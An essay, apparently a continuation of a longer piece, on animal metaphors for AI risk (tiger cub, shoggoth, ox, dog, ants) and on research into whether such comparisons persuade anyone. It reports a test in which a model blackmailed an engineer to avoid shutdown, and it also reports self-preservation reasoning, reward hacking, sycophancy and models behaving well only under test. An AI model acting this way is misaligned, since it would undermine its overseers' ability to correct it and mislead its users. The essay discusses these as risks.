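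Three months later he added that the cub "can already blackmail you", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He was referring to a safety test in which a language model threatened to reveal the affair of an engineer who was about to switch it off. Anthropic had invented the engineer and the affair, but the test still gives some evidence of what a model might do in a real office. Hinton was still using the tiger cub comparison in September 2026, when he spoke to the Indian broadcaster NDTV (*You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, 2026).

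The owner of a tiger cub can give it up while it is small, or try to raise it so that it never wants to hurt anyone. The second plan has a poor record with real tigers. In 2003 a tiger that had performed with the entertainer Roy Horn for years mauled him on stage in Las Vegas. In 2022 the United States banned people from acquiring big cats as pets. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on the most powerful systems, or a licence that few could get. Hinton wants more regulation, but also international institutes to study how to train AI to be benevolent, which is closer to raising the cub.

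Hinton's choice of a tiger expresses his worry about AI but gives no evidence for it. People know from observation what a grown tiger is like, but nobody has seen a fully developed AI. Someone who expected AI to turn out well could just as easily compare it to a Labrador puppy.

### A monster in a mask

The shoggoth comes from H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 story *At the Mountains of Madness*. In the story, an ancient race made shoggoths, which are shapeless creatures, to do its heavy work. They learned to imitate their masters' voices and then rebelled. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew a language model as a shoggoth with many eyes and tentacles and a small smiley face attached. The monster represented what a model learns from a vast amount of text, and the smiley face represented the later training that makes it polite.

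The drawing's lesson is that people shouldn't judge a model by how pleasant it is to talk to. They should fund research into what happens inside it and test how it behaves when the politeness fails. This is good advice, but the drawing depends on the friendly part being thin. Training a model to be polite changes many of the same numbers that hold its knowledge, so the politeness can't be cleanly separated from the rest of the model. Users have repeatedly persuaded chatbots to drop their politeness, which suggests that the training doesn't go deep enough, but doesn't show that something hostile was underneath.

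### Clark's creature

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI a creature without naming a species. In a speech at a conference in Berkeley, he recalled that as a child he was afraid of shapes in his bedroom, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) complains that some people are spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is "just a tool". He thinks people must see the creature for what it is before they can "tame it and live together".

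Some of Clark's reasons are weaker than others. One is a boat in a video game, which he and Dario Amodei wrote about in 2016. They had rewarded an AI player for its score, and it scored more by circling through the same targets, hitting walls and catching fire, than it could by finishing the race. The player did what they had rewarded, and anyone who watches the recording can see why, so its behavior isn't mysterious. The example shows that developers can easily reward the wrong thing, which could happen with a simple machine too.

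His other example fits the word "mysterious" better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's latest model at the time, showed many more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier models did, and Clark says that nobody can fully explain or predict what produces these signs.

Clark wants the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about lost jobs, harm to users' mental health and misaligned systems. That is a sensible demand whether or not AI is a creature. Drug companies have to report side effects, even though their products aren't alive. Clark says his proposals don't depend on whether the systems are sentient or only acting as if they were.

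### Who pays when the ox gores someone?

Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prefers to compare robots to animals that people have worked with for thousands of years. In *The New Breed* (2022, first published in 2021), she wants to replace what Isaac Asimov called the "Frankenstein complex", the fear of machines made in our image. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she says that comparing robots to people makes us expect them to rebel or take our place. Oxen pull ploughs and pigeons carry letters home without replacing the farmer or the letter writer.

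Darling's animal comparison leads her to hold an algorithm's manufacturer or trainer responsible for the harm it does. Lawmakers have long had to deal with animals that do unexpected harm. Under the Babylonian laws of Hammurabi, if an ox gored a man to death in the street without warning, his family had no claim. But if officials had told the owner that the ox gored people, and he had neither covered its horns nor tied it up, he owed half a mina of silver. Medieval courts sometimes tried the animal instead, with a defence lawyer. Darling thinks that people who want to hold an algorithm responsible are making the same mistake. Unless the manufacturer or trainer is held responsible, she warns, the blame for a crash may fall on a driver who had to watch the road while the car did 99% of the driving.

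The choice of animal matters in law. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for almost any damage it does, however careful they were. The keeper of an ox or a dog is generally liable only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous in that way. A judge who likened AI to Hinton's tiger would therefore hold its developer liable in cases where a judge who likened it to Darling's ox might not.

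Either rule would help someone knocked over by a delivery robot, but wouldn't do much about the disasters that worry Hinton, because a court can award damages only if it still exists and the defendant still obeys it. Darling also said in 2021 that robots had very specialised intelligence and could not completely take over anyone's job. That was a fair description of most robots then, but it doesn't fit AI agents that can spend hours writing software or break into other companies' systems. Oxen can't plan anything comparable. Her point about responsibility still holds, since a company decided to build and deploy the agent.

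### Could people domesticate AI as they did wolves?

Some people hope to breed a safe animal rather than manage a dangerous one. In *From HAL to Pal*, Watson asks whether a golden retriever that suddenly became as intelligent as a human would be dangerous, and expects it would mean well. She distinguishes taming, which changes one animal during its life, from domestication, which changes a line of animals through breeding. Hinton's cub could at best become tame. Watson proposes starting with an AI "doggy" of modest ability, giving it emotions and animal drives, and keeping it friendly while its abilities grow.

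The blogger daveshap points out that no one wrote a constitution for dogs. Wolves hung around human settlements, and people fed and kept the ones that were useful and didn't bite.

AI training has a good counterpart to a breeder's selection over generations, and in some ways a more effective one. A breeder has to choose between whole animals and wait for their young, whereas training can repeatedly adjust billions of numbers within weeks, in whatever direction improves the rated behaviour.

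Even breeding can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing only the tamest, and within a few generations some wagged their tails at people. *I like this hypothesis* (2014), a post on Freethought Blogs, attributes this speed to breeding that combined many small genetic variations, without needing large new mutations. Genes also interact in complex networks, so a change in one trait often alters others. Some of the foxes grew floppy ears and patchy coats, though biologists dispute how much of this came from Belyaev's breeding, because the foxes' ancestors had already lived on Canadian fur farms.

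Training an AI can also have side effects, some more serious than the floppy ears of domesticated animals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, its output sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans.

Selection also produces what the keepers reward, which may not be good for them. In the newsletter that carried his speech, Clark describes a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study of 11 models. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did. Users rated the flattering answers higher in quality, although the flattery made them less willing to repair a quarrel. If people keep the models they like best, as they kept the friendliest wolves, they may end up with models that flatter them.

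A wolf pup also doesn't know that it is in a breeding programme, and Belyaev never had to worry that his foxes were only pretending to be tame. But a model that can recognise a test might behave well only while someone is testing it, and its developers would then be selecting for good behaviour in tests.

**Dependence on the keeper.** A dog that bites its owner risks losing its food. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, but that dependence will shrink as people automate the work, as Butler foresaw. A stolen dog may pine for its family, but a model doesn't need any particular keeper, and a stolen copy runs just as well for the thief. The emotions and drives Watson describes might make a machine somewhat attached to its keeper, but they would also give it new reasons for conflict, just as many affectionate dogs growl at anyone who comes near their food.

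**A keeper who stays stronger.** This condition probably mattered most, and it no longer holds once AI becomes superintelligent. People have always been able to kill or drive away dogs that attacked them, so they never had to rely on a dog's good nature alone. A puppy also grows up to be about as strong as its parents, but developers want each new model to be more capable than the last. Watson's plan to increase ability gradually would give people more chances to notice a problem, but at some point they would have to let the AI become stronger than they were, which no breeder has ever done with an animal.

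Even a loyal dog might be a problem if it were as powerful as a superintelligent AI. A retriever wants people to feed it, keep it company and throw the ball. With that much power, it might love us and still make us throw balls for the rest of our lives.

The dog is also the most favorable example. People have domesticated only a few dozen of the many thousands of animal species, and the tiger isn't one of them. But training a model is more like breeding a dog than taking a cub from the wild, so the tiger isn't an obviously fairer choice. For developers, the history of dogs is a reason to go slowly and to stop building on models that behave dangerously while people can still stop those models.

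### A cub in April, chickens in May

Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub in April 2025 and humans to chickens in May. By August, Fortune (2025) was reporting his hope that AI would have "maternal instincts", which would make humans the babies. This reversed the roles in the tiger cub comparison, where people raise the AI.

The cub and chicken comparisons are consistent if they describe different times. Today people can still switch a model off or retrain it, as an owner can still pick up a cub. Later AI may be far more intelligent than people, who would then be in the chicken's position. Hinton seems to mean this, since he told Zhao (2025) that the risk is that AI "won't need us anymore" when it gets smarter. The mother comparison can fit the same sequence as the outcome he hopes for, in which people use the time when they still control AI to make sure that the more intelligent AI will be fond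 of them.

Bostrom's images also form a sequence, from sparrows that still have a choice because they haven't found the egg yet to gorillas that have none because humans are already here.

But a grown tiger would not put its owner in a chicken's position. A tiger is much stronger than a person but much less intelligent, and zoos hold tigers with fences, locked doors and dart guns. If AI grew up to be like a tiger, people could probably build a good enough cage. Hinton fears an AI that grows up to understand cages better than its keepers do, which no tiger has done. The owl in the fable is a closer comparison to such an AI, because the sparrows at least expect to ask it for advice.

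The motives also differ. A tiger may attack a person because it is hungry or frightened, but the builder destroys the anthill because they don't care about the ants. Keeping a tiger well fed removes one reason for it to attack, but feeding the builder wouldn't change how they treat ants. Since the remedies differ, a speaker who uses both images should say which danger they mean.

The images can also conflict when speakers apply them to the same moment. If people today are already like chickens, it makes no sense to tell them to raise the cub carefully. And nobody needs to prepare for life as a chicken if AI will always be like an ox, as Darling suggests. These are different predictions about how capable machines will become, and they still conflict when applied to different dates.

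### Does AI have an animal's drives?

Comparing AI to any animal suggests that it has drives and feelings, but it may have neither. A tiger gets hungry, defends its territory and feels pain because evolution gave it a body to keep alive, whereas a language model has no body and was not selected for survival. People are quick to see feelings in machines anyway. After Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, Buddhist temples in Japan held funerals for the broken ones. Making Science Public (2025) points to work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, who found eight ways writers make AI sound human and suggested how to avoid them.

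Yann LeCun, like Hinton a pioneer of deep learning, calls language models a tool. His interviewer Nicholas Thompson told Hinton that, in LeCun's view, people would have to design bad intentions into the models.

Hinton replied that a machine could reach the same behaviour without animal drives, because power and survival help with almost any goal. Hawking took the same reason from Omohundro. Hinton began to call survival a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." He was still making this argument in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI's main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

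This answers LeCun's point about design, at least for agents that plan ahead. It also makes the tiger cub a misleading comparison for Hinton's own argument. A cub's owner worries about instincts that will appear as it grows, however well she treats it, but if a machine reasons its way to self-preservation, its owner should worry about the goals she gives it and how much it can do to pursue them.

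"Tool" misleads in other ways. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can work for hours without anyone watching and take steps its user didn't ask for, as the model in the blackmail test did. "Tool" also suggests that the user is to blame for an accident, which suits the company that made it. Still, the word reminds people that somebody built the system to sell it, which "creature" can make them forget.

Writers can often avoid both words. The sentence "This program pursues a goal over many steps, and its makers can't reliably predict which steps" would justify most of what Clark and Hinton ask for, though without animal imagery it is much less likely to get a speaker on television.

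### What metaphors do to law

In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2023) collects 55 descriptions of AI and what each implies for policy. He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how we relate to it, what people use it for or what side effects it has. The animal belongs to the group about how we relate to AI, along with the tool and the slave. By his account, describing AI as an animal suggests that it can act for itself to some extent but lacks full human competence, and leads policymakers to ask whether it deserves protection from abuse and who is liable for what it does, especially in war.

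Hinton's fear is missing from that entry. Maas's animal is much closer to Darling's ox than to a tiger cub. He lists the danger of losing control under other headings, such as god-like AI and existential risk. He gives the shoggoth as an example of AI as an alien, a comparison that emphasises how inhuman and incomprehensible AI is and how it might deceive people. An official who read only the entry on animals would think about welfare and compensation but might never consider containment.

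Maas argues that a metaphor can affect policy at every stage, from what engineers build to how judges rule. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked the study of control and communication in machines and animals as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with" instead of "thinking machines". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "artificial intelligence" until 1987. Meanwhile, the US military spent $1 billion on a programme to build machines that think. The word "tool" may have held Soviet researchers back, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the political campaign behind it.

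His legal examples raise a similar doubt. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war. In copyright cases, artists call an image generator a collage tool, while its defenders compare it to an inspector who measures paintings. These metaphors clearly matter to the argument, but each side presumably picked the one that suited its case, and a judge might likewise pick one after deciding who should win.

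Maas recommends asking what a metaphor leaves out and what other metaphor someone could have used, rather than looking for the correct one. The tiger cub metaphor most obviously leaves out the company that built the AI and the other companies racing to build a more powerful one. Maas warns that plain definitions can influence policy too. He cites research showing that policymakers tend to define AI by how closely it matches human performance, while AI researchers more often define it by what the technology does. Defining AI by comparison with humans may direct attention towards future threats.

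## Do these comparisons change what people believe about AI?

Campaigners and expert witnesses use animals in their warnings to win people over, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether the comparisons work. Such an experiment would give randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI, with or without the animal, and compare their answers. The available evidence is all indirect, and comes from tests of AI warnings in general and from research on metaphors about other subjects.

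### Ants on a website, squirrels in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, says on its website in *The Race to AGI* that "godlike" AIs would by default wipe out humanity, much as ants are "just collateral damage for contractors building a house". ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that more than 100 UK lawmakers support its campaign. It also drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

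Lawmakers also hear animal comparisons from witnesses. At a Westminster hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 17 December 2025, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that the gap between a superintelligent system and the smartest humans would be like the gap between humans and squirrels (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He meant that people couldn't anticipate what it would do, and he advised never building one. Lord Murray of Blidworth immediately asked how to stop anyone from developing it. It's unclear whether the comparison persuaded him or he was already worried.

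At the same hearing, the MP Sir Desmond Swayne said that someone had sent him an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and that he had read only the introduction.

Lawmakers who make the comparison are harder to find. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI on 8 January for helping him prepare a speech on superintelligence. He mentioned the film *Ex Machina* and quoted Dylan Thomas and W. B. Yeats, but named no animal. Three weeks later, the Lords debated an international moratorium. Two speakers thanked ControlAI for its support, and again nobody compared humans to animals (Hansard, 2026). Speakers cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, a model that had tried blackmail in a test, and the treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer. Lord Clement-Jones repeated Stuart Russell's question about control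 but did not mention gorillas.

A former UK Defence Secretary, writing for the think tank RUSI, compared the threat from AI to nuclear war. That comparison may be more useful than an animal one to a politician who wants a treaty, because countries have signed treaties about nuclear weapons.

Television and podcast audiences hear the animal comparisons more often. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) describes a news interview in which Nate Soares said AI might treat humans "like we treat any other animal". An anchor replied that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she puts down poison without hesitation, though she doesn't hate the ant. She expected a more intelligent AI to reason the same way.

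The anchor understood that a machine could kill people without hating them, and she could explain it with her own example. But her example changed the argument, because she was trying to get rid of the ants and Hawking's engineer was not. Rise for Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, drew a different conclusion from the interview and told readers to start by caring for the animals that humans farm and experiment on. A comparison can therefore lead people to act on something other than AI.

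Other listeners find the comparison annoying. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that guests on political podcasts keep asking listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has defined intelligence. He says listeners get "a picture of helplessness" from the gorilla but don't learn which abilities would give a machine power over people who opposed it.

In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched an advertising campaign with a video about superintelligence. On Less Wrong, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the video makes viewers feel that human extinction would be bad, which they already believed, but never connects extinction to superintelligence. The ant comparison could make that connection in one sentence. Another user replied that the video seemed fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the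 idea that AI could kill everyone. The two disagree about what viewers already know, and a survey could easily settle that.

### Tests of warnings about AI

The largest relevant study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), examined which risks people worry about. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Some participants in the US and the UK saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats, according to the University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi worked.

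Critics had argued that warnings of extinction would distract people from current harms such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi found that the warnings made people more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms. The review adds that this finding doesn't settle whether such warnings distract governments or funders.

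Reading a few headlines can raise concern about AI, at least long enough to be measured in a survey. But the experiments compared different risks, not different ways of describing the same risk, so they can't show whether comparing humans to ants would have made the headlines about catastrophe more or less convincing.

In a second test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would get people to act. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about three times.

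Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to warn the public about extinction, whether or not they use an animal comparison. But the method measures only which messages people prefer, and it would have produced a ranking whether all 18 messages persuaded people or none did. People also aren't always good at predicting what would make them sign a petition. The test came from organisations that want to mobilise the public, including the Seismic Foundation, which had already identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects in earlier polling.

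Wording may matter a lot within a theme. The mental health messages scored badly on average, mostly because of one that began "AI was a good therapist". Without it, the theme's average rose to about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. The choice of animal might have a similar effect on messages about existential risk. However, Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation.

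The paper also suggests that extinction might be a hard subject because people engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. An animal comparison might help, because almost everyone has stepped on an ant or owned a pet. However, people would be drawing on the person's experience rather than the ant's. The paper describes its use of this psychology as inferential and calls for controlled studies.

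Researchers have tested other metaphors for AI, but not these animal comparisons. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, reports research on how to explain bias in AI to the public. The institute, which studies how to communicate social issues, first interviewed 50 people to try out seven metaphors comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a router saw. It then surveyed a total of 7,867 US adults in three experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. It randomly assigned people to read either a short message for at least 30 seconds or nothing, then asked about their understanding of AI and their support for policies.

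In a pilot survey of 250 people, the FrameWorks Institute found that reading a one-sentence definition of AI, with no metaphor, improved people's scores on questions about what AI is and does. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. Even so, if a study finds that people who read the anthill comparison learn more than people who read nothing, the cause may be the accompanying explanation rather than the comparison itself.

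### The beast of Addison

The best-known experiment on metaphor and opinion involved an animal metaphor. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as catching and jailing criminals, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others mostly proposed social reform.

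Few participants recognized the metaphor's influence on them. When asked what had influenced them most, nearly all cited the crime figures, and only about 3% mentioned the metaphor. ControlAI's comparison to ants could therefore have affected the speakers in the Lords even though they didn't mention ants in their speeches.

In another of the experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor to the end of the report, and the effect disappeared. They concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in the facts that follow. If so, the anthill comparison may have little effect when a speaker makes it after explaining the danger of AI.

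In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues published four follow-up experiments that found no such effect. They added a version of the report without any metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people's opinions before they read it. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The original experiments couldn't have shown this because everyone in them had read a metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments, using a revised list of answers, and found an effect again. The effect is probably real but small, and it seems to depend on details such as which answers people could choose from.

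Even if the original result is right, it applies more to Geoffrey Hinton's tiger cub comparison than to the anthill comparison, in which the animal stands for the listener. In the Addison experiment, the animal is the threat, and people respond to a beast by wanting to catch it and lock it up. Someone who hears that AI is a tiger cub might similarly want to cage it. The experiment also measured which remedy people chose for a problem they already accepted, whereas people who warn about superintelligence usually have to persuade their audience that there is a problem.

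Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined the available studies of metaphor and persuasion in 2002 and found that metaphors changed attitudes slightly more than plain language did. The correlation was about 0.07, where 0 means no difference. If half of all readers agreed with a message, that would mean about 53 or 54 of every 100 people who read the metaphor agreed, compared with 46 or 47 of every 100 who read the plain version. Stephanie Van Stee's 2018 update put the average correlation at just under 0.1.

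Sopory and Dillard found that a metaphor had a larger effect when it was new to the audience, came early and its subject was familiar. Animal comparisons about AI do poorly on novelty and familiarity, because speakers have compared humans to ants for more than a decade and superintelligent machines are a very unfamiliar subject. These average effects also come mostly from metaphors about other subjects, so animal comparisons could easily have a larger or smaller effect.

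### Why rising concern proves little

Someone might look for evidence in opinion polls instead of experiments, because animal comparisons have become common and many people are now worried about AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

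That figure shows how many people were worried at one time, not how many had changed their minds. It is three times the figure in an older survey, but different wording could account for much of the apparent rise. In the older survey, which Wilson cites in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 22% thought it moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. That question asked how likely extinction was by a certain date, while the newer one asked how much risk there was, and a person can think a 5% chance of extinction unlikely and still call it a moderate risk. The older results also varied. In a YouGov poll that Wilson cites, 44% called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely, twice the share in the other old survey.

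Even a real rise could have other causes. News of the escaped AI agents broke in July 2026, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that week that warnings from Anthropic insiders had alarmed lawmakers. People who followed the news that summer had plenty of reasons to worry about AI, even if they had never heard it compared to humans' treatment of gorillas.

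An earlier case separates the effect of events from that of messages more clearly. Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google searches made since ChatGPT came out. In 2023, hundreds of experts signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and newspapers around the world covered it, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The researchers note that searches are a rough measure of concern, but the timing fits the news stories about these deaths much better than the campaigns.

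Public worry about AI can also make the comparisons more common. When something alarming happens, producers invite people like Soares to explain it, and he uses his comparisons. Worry and mentions of ants would then rise together even if the comparisons had never persuaded anyone.

Surveying an audience before and after a talk avoids some of these problems, because little else can influence people in between. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes such a survey at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. But people who go to a talk about AI risk are not typical of the public, and a talk contains many arguments. If the audience leaves more worried, we can't tell from a survey which argument was responsible. ControlAI's support in Parliament is similarly hard to interpret, because its campaign combines briefings, expert warnings and thousands of messages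 from constituents.

### An experiment that would settle it

To find out what the animals contribute, researchers would have to change the animal and leave everything else alone. This is harder than it sounds, because each animal usually comes with its own prediction. The shared warning would therefore have to be one that fits them all, such as this:

"Companies are trying to build machines far more intelligent than any person. If they succeed and can't control the machines, what happens to humanity will depend on what the machines want."

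Each group would then read one more sentence.

| Group | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Ant | In the same way, what happens to an ants' nest depends on the people who want to build there. |
| Gorilla | In the same way, what happens to wild gorillas depends on the people who want to use their forest. |
| Pet | In the same way, what happens to a pet dog depends on the people who own it. |
| Livestock | In the same way, what happens to a chicken on a farm depends on the people who keep it. |
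| No animal | In other words, people would no longer be the ones who decide what happens to them. |

The last group matters most, as Steen's experiments showed. It reads the same warning at about the same length, so any difference between it and the ant group should come from the ant comparison. A sixth group could read a comparison without an animal, such as one to passengers who depend on a pilot, to test whether any comparison works as well as one with an animal. A seventh could read nothing, like FrameWorks' control group, to show the effect of the warning by itself.

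Researchers should ask for people's views before and after they read an animal comparison. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used this design to test human-like descriptions of AI. Between two surveys, participants read one of five packets of articles. Four were written in either human-like or plain language, and the fifth emphasised severe, large-scale risks. Asking twice shows how each person's view changed, which matters for animal comparisons because they might push people in opposite directions. If an ant comparison made a third of readers more worried and another third less worried, perhaps because they felt frightened or insulted, the average might not move.

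Studies could ask readers to estimate the chance that humans will lose control of AI, but they should also ask separately how intelligent and how safe readers expect AI to be. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* asked for ratings of this kind after telling people that AI would probably become far more intelligent than any human. Separate questions are useful because a reader could accept the gorilla comparison's point about intelligence and still conclude, like Steve Wozniak, that such an intelligent machine would look after us.

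To test comprehension, the researchers could ask why the machine might harm people and offer several answers: it hates them, it malfunctions, it needs something from them, or its goals take no account of them. The Independent's writer had read the anthill story and still thought Hawking's machines would kill us by accident, and so would have got this wrong. A comparison might improve people's understanding without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

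Observing what people do would measure their willingness to act better than asking what they would do. The survey could offer to send a message to participants' representatives, or let them give part of their payment to a charity of their choice. Researchers should record which charity each person chooses, since some who read the livestock sentence might give to one that helps farm animals. They should also contact everyone again a month later, because an effect that fades within days is of little use to a campaign.

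The experiment would need a lot of people. If the animals work about as well as the average metaphor, the difference between two groups would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or three or four points on a scale of 0 to 100 if answers vary by about 25 points. The usual formula for the size of each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The other numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With *d* at 0.14, each group needs about 800 people, so five groups need 4,000. Testing four animals against the same control gives chance four opportunities to produce a false alarm, and correcting for that raises the total to about 5,700.

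Testing whether the ant comparison is more persuasive than the gorilla comparison would require even more people, because their effects probably differ less from each other than from the effect of plain language. If the difference between the two animals were half the difference between either one and plain language, each group would need four times as many people, or about 3,200. Trippenbach's sample of 1,063, split into five groups, was large enough to reliably detect only an effect about twice the size of the average metaphor's. Hoes and Gilardi's sample of 10,800 would have been large enough to compare each animal with plain language, but not to rank the animals.

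## Why do some listeners reject the comparison or lose hope?

Warnings about AI make some people less worried. The research group AI Impacts asked about 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, showed each of them one argument, and then asked again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. Some of this was noise, since people who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because they couldn't select the same number twice. But in a small earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it.

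A message backfires when it moves people away from the belief or action the speaker wanted to encourage. An animal comparison might backfire because it insults listeners, leaves them without hope, accuses them of cruelty or comes from someone they don't trust. Researchers have tested fear and distrust using warnings about AI, but those warnings didn't mention animals. The evidence about insult and accusation comes from research on other topics.

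### Does it insult people?

Calling someone an animal usually lowers them. *Why it's so offensive when we call people animals* (2017) connects this to the "great chain of being", an ancient ranking with God and the angels at the top, then humans, then animals. The psychologist Nick Haslam and two colleagues asked people about forty common animal names for humans. According to *Intergroup metaphors* (Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer, 2016), the most offensive names were of two kinds. Some, such as "rat" and "leech", transfer disgust from the animal to the person. Others, such as "ape" and "dog", imply that the person is less than human. Hofstadter's cockroach comparison could offend in the first way and Bostrom's gorilla comparison in the second.

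In a second study, people who read about someone calling another person an animal found it more offensive when the tone was hostile, when the target belonged to a different group and when the target was a woman. Most people who warn about AI aren't hostile, and they include themselves among the ants, so they should cause little offence. Masayoshi Son risked more offence in 2023, when he compared only people who refused to use AI to goldfish, than in 2025, when he said everyone would be like fish.

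The gorilla comparison needs more care than the ant comparison because racists have called Black people apes since colonial times. Haslam and colleagues describe experiments from 2008 in which Americans still associated Black people with apes. After seeing words related to apes, participants thought police violence against a suspect was more justified if they believed he was Black than if they believed he was white. A speaker who says "we" will be the gorillas means all humans, but some listeners may have heard the comparison before as a racist insult.

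*Excluded From All Humanity* found in two studies that social exclusion hurts its targets more when it comes with an animal metaphor. This finding probably doesn't apply to a warning about the whole human species, because such a warning doesn't exclude anyone.

The direction of a comparison also matters. In *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012) asked 36 Australian students to write for ten minutes about how humans and animals are similar. About half wrote that humans are like animals, and the rest that animals are like humans. The students then marked which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to care about. Those who had compared animals to humans marked about 20, and the others about 14. But the students had chosen the direction themselves, so those who already cared about animals may have been more likely to compare animals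 to humans.

In the second study, the researchers chose for them, by giving students one of two editorials. Those who read that animals are like humans marked 15 animals, against 10 for those who read that humans are like animals. They also thought a cow or sheep could feel more, though not that it could think more. (The researchers left out two people in the second group who had marked more than 23 animals each, which widened the gap.)

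The third study, of 109 Canadian students, added a group that wrote about something else.

| Essay question | Animals marked | Willingness to defend mistreated human groups (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| What makes animals similar to humans? | 14.6 | 82.8 |
| What makes humans similar to animals? | 10.7 | 71.4 |
| What makes telephones similar to computers? | 10.9 | 77.0 |

Comparing humans to animals affected students' concern for animals no more than writing about telephones did. It may have made them slightly less willing to defend other people, but the gap of about six points could easily be chance. The study therefore provides no good evidence that the comparison makes people think less of humans, though it didn't measure whether anyone felt insulted.

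Bastian and colleagues' explanation suggests another reason why listeners resist. People know far more about humans than about other animals, so they think of many features the animal lacks when they start with humans, but few that only the animal has when they start with the animal. Someone who hears that humans would be like ants may therefore list language, science and armies, and so supply the counterarguments that AI Impacts printed under its arguments.

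Raising an audience's opinion of animals first may not make the comparison less insulting. In *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) tested a similar approach by describing animals as having feelings, intentions and beliefs. Children and adults then saw animals as more like humans, but they were no less ready to liken an outside group of people to animals.

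### Fear with nothing to do about it

An ant can't stop people from building a dam that floods its anthill. Listeners who take that part of the comparison seriously may conclude that they can't do anything about AI either.

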